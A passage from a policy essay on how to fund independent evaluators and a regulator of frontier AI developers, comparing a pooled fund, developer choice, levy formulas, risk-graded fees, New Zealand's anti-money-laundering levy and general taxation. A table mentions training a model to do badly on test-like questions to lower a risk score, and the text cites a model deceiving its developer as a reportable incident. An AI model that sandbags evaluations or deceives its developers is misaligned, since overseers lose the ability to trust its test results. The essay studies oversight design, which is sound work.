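Kalkar and colleagues would take the choice away from companies altogether. One body would decide which IVOs qualify, and a separately governed fund administrator would collect compulsory fees, assign the work and pay for it. The process would run as follows:

1. An IVO bids by submitting a plan that sets out what it will test, how, and what access it needs.
2. The administrator first rules out bids that fall short on expertise, methods or security, and only then compares prices.
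3. The company may object that the IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks the right skills, but it may not pick a replacement.
4. The administrator pays at agreed stages, such as the end of data collection and the delivery of the report.

An IVO would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The second rule is sensible because paying per fault would encourage trivial findings. But the plan does not directly reward accuracy, which is the part of the Gujarat package with the best separate evidence behind it. It does set aside a reserve for repeat evaluations, and IVOs whose work failed quality reviews would get fewer assignments.

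Several team members work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, which could benefit from such a fund. The team also wants the fund to cover far more than frontier developers, including companies that use AI for hiring or teaching.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority uses a simpler model, which Kalkar et al. also describe. It can appoint an expert to review a firm and make the firm pay. The expert then relies on the regulator, not the firm, for future work, and no fund is needed. With only about five frontier developers to examine, a government could start this way.

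#### The case for letting developers choose

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government authorise several private overseers and let developers choose whether to join one, and which. Developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The overseers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, which Ball thinks would suit a fast-changing technology better than a single regulator.

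Ball's argument is strongest while nobody knows the best way to test a model, because a single official method could be wrong. But protection from lawsuits makes a certificate valuable to the developer, much as a AAA rating was valuable to a bank. Ball acknowledges the risk of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards. Connecticut is trying a milder version in a pilot programme that became law in 2026. The state can approve up to five independent verification organisations, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

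### Who pays the assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The promises were voluntary, so no law decides who pays. Kalkar and colleagues write that a developer usually either agrees to let an evaluator in or commissions the work and pays for it. Their example of the second arrangement is Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture.

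METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has staff embedded at both companies. It says it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations. It relies mainly on donations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. OpenAI has also made agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, but it is not clear whether it pays them.

Accenture's position is the most awkward, because it also earns money by helping clients adopt Anthropic's models. An unfavorable evaluation could hurt that business as well as the evaluation contract. The accounting rules written after Enron address this kind of conflict of interest, and Kalkar's team would similarly ban IVOs from selling advice to the companies they examine.

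Unpaid evaluators still depend on the developer for access. Anthropic's *An Update on Independent Evaluators* (October 2026) states that the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) states that the company can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Both companies agreed to these terms and could decline to renew them. An evaluator that relies on a few donors also has to please them, and donors can have their own views about AI risk. A levy would address the funding problem, but evaluators would also need a legal right of access, which the FRONTIER Act would give to IVOs.

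### Too few examiners

A fund can assign independent examiners only if enough of them exist. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year and 34 in its second, and more firms wanted the work than the researchers could use. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff. Many evaluators and developers have worked together and think about risk in similar ways, so an evaluator could miss the same problem as the developer even without financial pressure.

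ARI's final phase would need many examiners. ARI lists five types of risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If two IVOs examined each of five developers for each type of risk, every cycle would require 50 examinations, not counting the government's own. If only two IVOs understood biological weapons, both would have to examine every developer, so rotation could only swap their places.

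A pooled fund could help solve this shortage over time. Kalkar's team would reserve part of the money for training, shared methods and new entrants, which no single developer has much reason to pay for. An independent body could also offer higher salaries than the government's testing centre can. In the meantime, it makes sense to rely on government examiners, as ARI proposes, although they would have to come from the same small group of experts.

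There are also limits to how well anyone can check auditors' work. A second team can check a pollution reading by measuring again ten days later. Similarly, another auditor can rerun a test on the same version of a model, or check whether a developer kept a promise in its framework. But whether the framework is good enough is a matter of judgement, and two honest experts may disagree. A bonus for matching a second opinion might then teach auditors to agree with one another.

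### Delay

A developer could hire a firm it already knows faster than a fund administrator could assign an examiner. Leading laboratories release a new model about every two months. If the administrator needed four weeks to collect and compare bids, two weeks to settle an objection and four weeks for the tests, the process would take ten weeks, longer than the gap between releases.

The time spent appointing an examiner matters only if a model's release has to wait for the result. Assessments under the FRONTIER Act take place at least every six months and do not hold up releases. If a law requires approval before release, the administrator could appoint examiners for several years at a time instead of for each model. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms longer than a year for complex audits, because a new auditor needs time to learn how the client works. Longer terms also give an examiner more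 time to grow close to the company, so a legislature would have to weigh faster approvals against the examiner's independence.

Disputes over access could cause longer delays than the assignment. Kalkar's team proposes having an arbitrator settle them and letting examiners report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Developers would then have less to gain by withholding documents until time ran out.

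### Who could capture the fund

With a fund, an administrator would choose the examiners instead of the developers, which would give developers a reason to influence the administrator. Kalkar's team would keep both companies and IVOs off the fund's governing body, have a public body approve its budget, and require a yearly independent audit. Companies could still give technical advice on what each contract should require, which would give them an opportunity to press for narrower tests.

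If one fund paid for every examination, evaluators would also become more dependent on a single customer. An evaluator that upsets one developer today may still find work with another, but one that upset the fund's administrator could lose all its income from frontier AI. This could happen even if the administrator weren't corrupt. The SEC's repeated replacement of the accounting board shows how quickly an overseer's leaders can change, and new leaders might not want evaluators who had embarrassed a favoured company or contradicted the government.

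Dividing the work between institutions would reduce this risk. ARI would have the government accredit and supervise IVOs, assign some of them and run the fund. Kalkar's team would separate the administrator from the people who decide which IVOs qualify, but keep both within one organisation. Gujarat goes further by using software to choose at random. There are so few AI evaluators that a lottery would often have only two or three names in it, and the officials who decide which firms qualify could influence the outcome by leaving one out.

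## Setting the rate, the base and the safeguards of an AI levy

A pooled fund for frontier AI would collect from perhaps five companies, so the formula for dividing the cost matters more than it would in an industry with hundreds of payers. Suppose a federal overseer costs $100 million a year, the amount the June draft of the federal AI bill authorised, and developers pay all of it. Suppose also that the payers are Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI.

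### One budget divided five ways

Under a pro rata assessment, each company pays the budget multiplied by its share of the fee base. For the third quarter of 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives revenue of $16.96 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. Alphabet's revenue was $127.58 billion, according to *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026), and SpaceX's was $14.6 billion, according to *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026). Meta's figures below are a quarter of its 2024 results, which probably understates them. The five companies' combined quarterly revenue is $210.3 billion. OpenAI's share is 10 ÷ 210.3, or 4.8%, so it would pay $4.8 million of a $100 million budget.

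The other bases need some assumptions. SpaceX had just made its first operating profit as a public company (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), which the table puts at $0.5 billion. Developers do not publish comparable figures for training compute, and no overseer yet reviews every model. The table therefore assumes that OpenAI uses 30% of the group's training compute, Alphabet 25% and the others 15% each. It also assumes 20 reviews a year: seven of OpenAI's models, five of Anthropic's, four of Alphabet's and two each of Meta's and SpaceX's.

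Each cell shows the yearly bill in millions of dollars, then as a percentage of the latest annualized revenue.

| | Equal shares | Revenue | Operating profit | Training compute | Models reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 20.0 (0.004%) | 60.7 (0.012%) | 69.5 (0.014%) | 25.0 (0.005%) | 20.0 (0.004%) |
| Meta | 20.0 (0.012%) | 19.6 (0.012%) | 29.7 (0.018%) | 15.0 (0.009%) | 10.0 (0.006%) |
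| Anthropic | 20.0 (0.029%) | 8.1 (0.012%) | 0 | 15.0 (0.022%) | 25.0 (0.037%) |
| SpaceX | 20.0 (0.034%) | 6.9 (0.012%) | 0.9 (0.001%) | 15.0 (0.026%) | 10.0 (0.017%) |
| OpenAI | 20.0 (0.050%) | 4.8 (0.012%) | 0 | 30.0 (0.075%) | 35.0 (0.088%) |

Profit is the worst of these bases. OpenAI and Anthropic lost money in the quarter, so they would pay nothing, while Alphabet and Meta would pay 99% of the bill. Anthropic had made a $974 million operating profit three months earlier. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the change to the cost of renting computers. A fee on profit would therefore fall when a developer bought more computing power, roughly when an overseer would want to look more closely. The bill would also depend on which measure of profit the law used. In the same quarter, Alphabet's operating income rose 30% and its net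 income fell 24%, largely because of losses on shares it owns.

Equal shares are easy to calculate, but they would take about 13 times as large a fraction of OpenAI's revenue as of Alphabet's. A newcomer with revenue just over New York's $500 million threshold would become the sixth payer and owe $16.7 million, or 3.3% of its revenue. If shares were proportional to revenue, it would owe about $60,000.

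A different problem with charging per model reviewed is that developers influence the count. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. At $5 million a review, a company would have a reason to call a new model an update, and it might delay a safety fix that counted as a substantial modification.

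Revenue looks like the best base, but it needs careful definition. Dina reports that when a cloud company sells access to the developers' models, Anthropic records the whole sale as revenue, whereas OpenAI sometimes records only the part it keeps, so their figures are not quite comparable. Counting only AI revenue would make the base harder to define. SpaceX's $7.6 billion of quarterly AI revenue includes money from leasing out computers, and Gerut mentions a reported deal with Anthropic. Under such a deal, the levy would charge SpaceX on the rent and Anthropic on the sales that the rented computers made possible.

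The choice between total and AI revenue also greatly changes how much each developer pays. If a levy on AI revenue counted Google's cloud division ($30.7 billion), SpaceX's AI revenue, all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue and nothing for Meta, Anthropic's bill would rise from $8.1 million to $26 million. Total revenue is a cruder base, since most of Alphabet's comes from advertising. But New York already needs that figure, including affiliates' revenue, to decide who counts as a large developer, and auditors check it.

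The levy also depends on which year's revenue it uses. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives OpenAI's 2024 revenue as $3.7 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts its sales at about $50 billion a year by the end of November 2026. Ofcom used 2024 revenue to set its 2026 platform fees, and an AI levy with the same delay would charge OpenAI on less than a tenth of its current sales. Using the latest completed year and correcting the bill afterwards would be fairer to slower-growing companies.

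### When the largest payer leaves

If a company that pays a share *s* of the bill leaves the levy, every other company's bill is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). If the levy were based on revenue, losing OpenAI would raise the others' bills by 5%. Losing Alphabet would multiply them by 2.5, and Meta would then pay half the budget. A company could leave without moving abroad if it stopped training its own frontier models and licensed a competitor's.

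The four remaining companies could easily afford the increase, since they would still pay only 0.03% of their revenue. The greater danger is that one company's complaints would carry too much weight with the overseer. The largest payer covers at least 20% of the bill in every column of the table, and 61% if the levy is based on revenue. By comparison, Washington Mutual supplied at most 15% of the income of the regulator that failed to control it.

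A partial fix, modelled on the EU's platform fee, would be to cap what any company pays and divide the remainder among the others. If no company could pay more than 40% of the total, Alphabet would owe $40 million, Meta $29.8 million, Anthropic $12.3 million, SpaceX $10.6 million and OpenAI $7.3 million. The smaller four would pay 0.018% of revenue instead of 0.012%. The overseer would still depend heavily on Alphabet, because no formula can spread a bill widely among five companies. Adding a large equal share would spread the bill more evenly but fall hardest on newcomers.

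### Why so small a charge changes little

A $100 million levy based on revenue would cost each company about an hour's worth of sales a year. Like New York's levy, it would not vary with how safe a company was.

Making the bill depend on safety would not help much at this size. Anthropic sells about $184 million worth of services a day. If holding back a new model for a month to finish testing it cost the company 2% of that month's sales, it would lose about $110 million. Cancelling Anthropic's whole $8.1 million bill as a reward would cover 7% of that loss. A reward large enough to outweigh the loss would exceed the overseer's entire budget.

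A charge on compute would have a similarly small effect. If the five companies together spent $50 billion a year on training, a $100 million levy would raise that cost by 0.2%, so any effect on their conduct would have to come from the inspectors the levy funds.

### Grading the fee by risk

A legislature could still charge riskier developers more, either to encourage caution or because they need more supervision. But it is hard to find a measure that falls only when the risk falls. A developer could lower its score on each of several candidate measures without becoming safer.

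| Measure | Where it comes from | How a developer could lower its score |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Government tests such as DualChem, and developers' own tests | Train a model to do badly on questions that resemble the test |
| The developer's own risk rating | The safety framework it must publish | Set the danger thresholds so high that no model reaches them |
| Incidents | Reports to the state | Investigate slowly or keep quiet |
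| Audit findings | Outside audits, compulsory in Illinois from 2028 | Choose a lenient auditor or narrow the audit's scope |
| Training compute | The developer's records | Train a smaller model on a larger model's answers |

Private tests run by the government are the hardest of these to manipulate, but they measure capability rather than risk. A model capable of dangerous chemistry may have strong safeguards. A fee on capability would charge careful and careless companies alike, and would also apply to useful scientific ability.

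Incidents are the fee base closest to actual harm, but few would meet New York's definition. A critical safety incident has to involve death or injury, a catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. In most years each company would probably report none. A broader definition would produce more data but also more disputes about which incidents count.

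A charge on incidents would also weaken the reporting that oversight depends on. A company that cares only about money will report an incident if the charge is lower than the penalty for hiding it multiplied by the chance of discovery. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, so if the chance of discovery is 20%, hiding an incident is cheaper on average than paying any charge above $200,000. This calculation leaves out lawsuits and bad publicity, but fear of those can also discourage reporting. The 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a charge would also give developers a reason not to investigate ambiguous cases.

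Confidentiality is another obstacle. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law and publishes only anonymised totals. With five payers, anyone who saw a bill jump after an incident would know which company had the problem. The state would have to keep the bills secret or give up some of the privacy that encourages companies to report.

The most workable version would copy the surcharge that US national banks pay for a poor safety rating. The overseer would inspect a developer, list the faults and raise its fee only if it missed a deadline to fix them. Reporting a problem early would then not raise the fee. Doubling Anthropic's share would raise $8.1 million, enough to pay for follow-up inspections but too little to deter a company of its size. Deterrence would still have to come from fines, liability or the power to stop a release.

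### New Zealand's levy by risk class

In 2026, New Zealand adopted a simpler way to share costs by risk, grading whole industries. The charges will help pay for checks against money laundering and terrorist financing. DLA Piper's *Another step in New Zealand's AML/CFT reform programme* (2026) explains that a new Act makes the Department of Internal Affairs the sole supervisor in place of three agencies and lets the government charge the firms that the system covers.

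The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering Financing of Terrorism* (2026) first sorted the work by who benefits. Policy advice benefits everyone, so taxpayers would pay for it. The ministry classed most supervision, guidance and financial intelligence as "club goods", which benefit a limited group that a government can charge. For its international work, which mixes the two, it proposed recovering half the cost. The levy would raise about NZ$27.3 million a year.

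Only industries that official assessments rate as high or medium-high risk would pay. The ministry proposed that banks pay 85% of the levy, casinos and the national betting agency 9%, and a mixed group that includes law firms, estate agents and cryptocurrency businesses 6%. Each group would have its own fee base. Banks would pay 0.00322% of their assets, with an exemption below NZ$1.5 billion, and casinos would pay based on the money that players lose. The ministry estimated that the levy would cost banks just over 0.2% of their pre-tax profits.

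For the mixed group, the ministry preferred to divide the cost between industries by how many compliance assessments supervisors had made in each, and then charge the larger firms within each industry. Over two years, supervisors made 18 assessments among the 22 cryptocurrency firms and 74 among the 1,283 accountants. Spread evenly within each industry, the cost came to NZ$3,220 for each cryptocurrency firm and NZ$230 for each accountant. The method tracks the supervisors' effort fairly well, but supervisors decide whom to assess, so an industry's fee partly reflects how much they worried about it beforehand.

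The ministry could not charge high-risk industries in this group more than medium-high ones because it lacked consistent data. DLA Piper objected that this left out real differences in risk. New Zealand Law Society (2026) argued that risk also varies greatly between law firms. New Zealand could not make these distinctions even though it passed its anti-money-laundering law in 2009 and has published risk assessments of whole industries, and AI overseers have far less information to work with.

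The banks' trade association, NZBA (2026), distinguished inherent risk, the danger of an activity before any precautions, from residual risk, the danger that remains after them. This distinction would matter for AI too. A fee on inherent risk is easier to set, but it gives a firm no credit for precautions. The ministry made only a vague allowance for banks' controls, by charging them 85% of the cost rather than more.

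In July the Cabinet approved the levy with a change that smaller banks had wanted. According to MinterEllison's *Cabinet approves final structure of AML/CFT levy* (2026), banks with more than NZ$101 billion of assets will pay 80% of the total, and smaller banks 5%. The ministry's figures imply that only four banks are that large. If those banks are charged in proportion to their assets, ANZ alone will pay about 27% of the levy. So although the supervisor oversees thousands of firms and also receives public money, it will depend on a few payers almost as much as an AI overseer would.

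New Zealand's division of the work between levy payers and taxpayers would suit frontier AI much better than the classes would. Copying the classes would achieve little because, with five developers, each class would contain one or two companies, and assigning a company to a class would amount to setting its bill.

### Safeguards

The public share should be a percentage of the budget, with a ceiling on what developers can pay. Neither drug reviews nor Superfund has such a rule, and the taxpayers' share of both has shrunk. Suppose taxpayers owe $30 million of the $100 million and developers at most $70 million. If legislators cut the public share to $15 million, developers can't make up the difference, so the overseer loses $15 million. The drug law goes further and stops the fees altogether when public funding falls below a minimum. That puts more pressure on legislators, but if they still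 cut the funding, the overseer would lose its fees as well.

Companies should pay the levy before the year it covers begins, as platforms do in the EU. Ofcom sent its first bills half a year into its charging year. New Zealand will begin collecting a year after its levy-funded work started, and the ministry preferred to recover the NZ$22.5 million shortfall over five years. A new AI overseer would need a loan or a grant for its first year, and California's proposed AI commission would have had one.

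Developers that pay the levy should have no part in setting the overseer's goals. The FDA's experience with negotiated review deadlines is a warning against letting them do so. Developers could comment publicly on a proposed budget and fee rule, as reactor owners do, but should not negotiate how quickly the overseer finishes its reviews.

The reserve should be large enough to cover the largest payer's bill for a year, in case that company refuses to pay during a legal dispute. If developers pay $70 million in total and no company pays more than 40% of that, the reserve should be $28 million. That is about 15 weeks of spending, close to the 14-week limit on the FDA's reserve. Anything above it should automatically reduce the next year's bills, as the EU's surplus does, so that unspent money does not pile up as it did in the Nuclear Waste Fund. The overseer also needs standing permission to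 collect and spend levies during a government shutdown, when the FDA could still spend drug fees it had already collected but could not collect new ones.

Spending rules should let the overseer use levy money for a broad range of work that concerns the payers, and strictly limit its use for anything else. An AI levy should explicitly cover incidents after a model's release, to avoid a gap like the early one in drug-safety monitoring. Fines should go to the general budget so that the overseer does not profit from them. New Zealand will publish a yearly account of what its levy raised, what it paid for and what it is likely to cost next. Payers will also want evidence of value for money, but the ministry admitted that it had no measure showing that its costs were efficient.

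A fixed expiry date would be a mistake because it would give payers the leverage that drug companies have at each renewal of their user fees, and the levy could lapse as the Superfund taxes did. A compulsory review every three years, like New Zealand's, would force officials to justify the rate while the levy continued.

### Newcomers, foreign developers and overlapping bills

Basing the levy on revenue answers the complaint that it would protect incumbents from new competitors, because the newcomer in the example pays $60,000. It also avoids a sudden jump in fees at the threshold. With equal shares, a company would owe almost $17 million as soon as its revenue passed $500 million. The main expense of entering a regulated market is the paperwork, testing and auditing, which a different fee formula will not make cheaper, so legislators who want to help newcomers should first try to reduce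 those costs.

Developers that publish their models' weights, the files that let anyone run a model, are harder to charge. New York's law counts making a model available for others to copy as deploying it, so a foreign company that offered New Yorkers a download could owe the levy if its corporate group had enough revenue. Collecting from a company with no American office or assets would be difficult. Companies that host such a model for customers would owe nothing for it, because the levy falls on whoever trained it. If foreign developers escape the levy, that is unfair to the developers that pay, but saving 0.012% of revenue gives a foreign competitor no real advantage. The unfairness would grow if the levy also paid for testing foreign models, so taxpayers should fund that work.

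Developers are also unlikely to move to avoid the fee, since New York's applies to anyone who deploys a frontier model there. A company would have to give up its customers in the state to save about an hour's revenue a year. It might move its laboratories to escape strict rules, but it could also do so if taxes funded the oversight. Vixio's *How the Trend for Self-Funding Regulators is Reshaping Jurisdictional Competition* (2026) argues that industry-funded supervision now affects how countries compete for financial business. The more serious risk is that governments let developers choose their overseer, for instance by accepting registration in one state as sufficient for all. Overseers would then compete for fees from a few developers, as bank regulators competed for fees from banks.

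Several states may charge for the same work. The duties in New York's law add to those under other laws, so a developer would get no credit for paying another state. If ten states each ran a $10 million office and charged by worldwide revenue, OpenAI would owe $4.8 million in total. It could afford that, but ten offices would be reading the same safety frameworks. New York's regulator may already accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule if the developer sends the state a copy of each report. Legislators could write a similar rule for fees, deducting what a developer has already paid another government for the same work.

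More funding alone would not settle doubts about a levy's legitimacy. People who distrust AI companies may also distrust a regulator those companies fund, even if the formula is set in law and no company has ever influenced a decision. Payers can also feel that they are charged unfairly. The Law Association (2026), a New Zealand lawyers' group, complained that the split of costs between public and private benefit was still unresolved, and that the ministry's proxies for risk might be inaccurate. Publishing every bill, the reasons for it and every meeting with a payer would help with both problems, but some suspicion would remain.

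### The case for paying out of general taxation

The strongest argument for tax funding is that preventing a catastrophe benefits everyone, including people who never use AI. New Zealand's ministry gives national security as its example of a public good, and much of CAISI's testing is national security work. The New Zealand banks argued that many of the club goods they were billed for were really public goods. Their argument is stronger for AI, because a well-run system against money laundering gives banks access to world markets, whereas developers gain little identifiable benefit from oversight.

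The sum is also too small to need a special charge, since $100 million is about 30 cents for each person in the United States. Collecting it from five companies instead requires a register, a definition of revenue, a rule for late corrections and a legal department. The EU and Britain have both faced Meta in court over modest platform fees. Ordinary taxes already exist, and nobody can delay them by challenging the AI overseer's levy formula.

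Taxes would also remove the dependence on Alphabet. No single taxpayer matters enough to threaten the overseer's budget, and because the overseer would not bill companies, it would have no reason to care whether one stays. It could work on whatever looked most dangerous, including a small laboratory below the threshold or a model from abroad, without having to justify that work to companies paying a levy. Legislators would have to vote for its budget, so they would have to ask what it had achieved.

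There is also no good evidence that fees produce better oversight than taxes. Research on drug approvals found that more staff sped up reviews and that who paid them mattered little. Britain's AI Security Institute is funded by taxes and has roughly eight times CAISI's budget, so a government that wants a capable overseer can fund one from taxes. A levy can also give legislators an excuse to withdraw public funding. New Zealand's separate 2026 levy for supervising banks and insurers is expected to save the government NZ$209 million over four years, according to NBR's *Govt announces new levy on financial firms to help fund RBNZ* (2026). Chapman Tripp's *Consultation on new prudential levy* (2026) describes plans for the levy to recover the whole cost of that supervision.

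The case for a levy depends partly on how legislatures behave in practice. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in 2026, and it let Superfund's appropriations shrink while cleanups waited for money. If Congress reliably provided $100 million a year, the only remaining argument for a levy would be fairness, which justifies charging developers only for the examination of their own models.

Congress could give the overseer a standing appropriation for several years from general revenue, which would provide some of the stability of a levy without charging developers. This would avoid disputes over the formula and dependence on five payers, and the Supreme Court's ruling on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau suggests that it would be lawful. Its weakness is political, because no group would have as strong a reason to defend it as drug companies have to defend the fees they pay.
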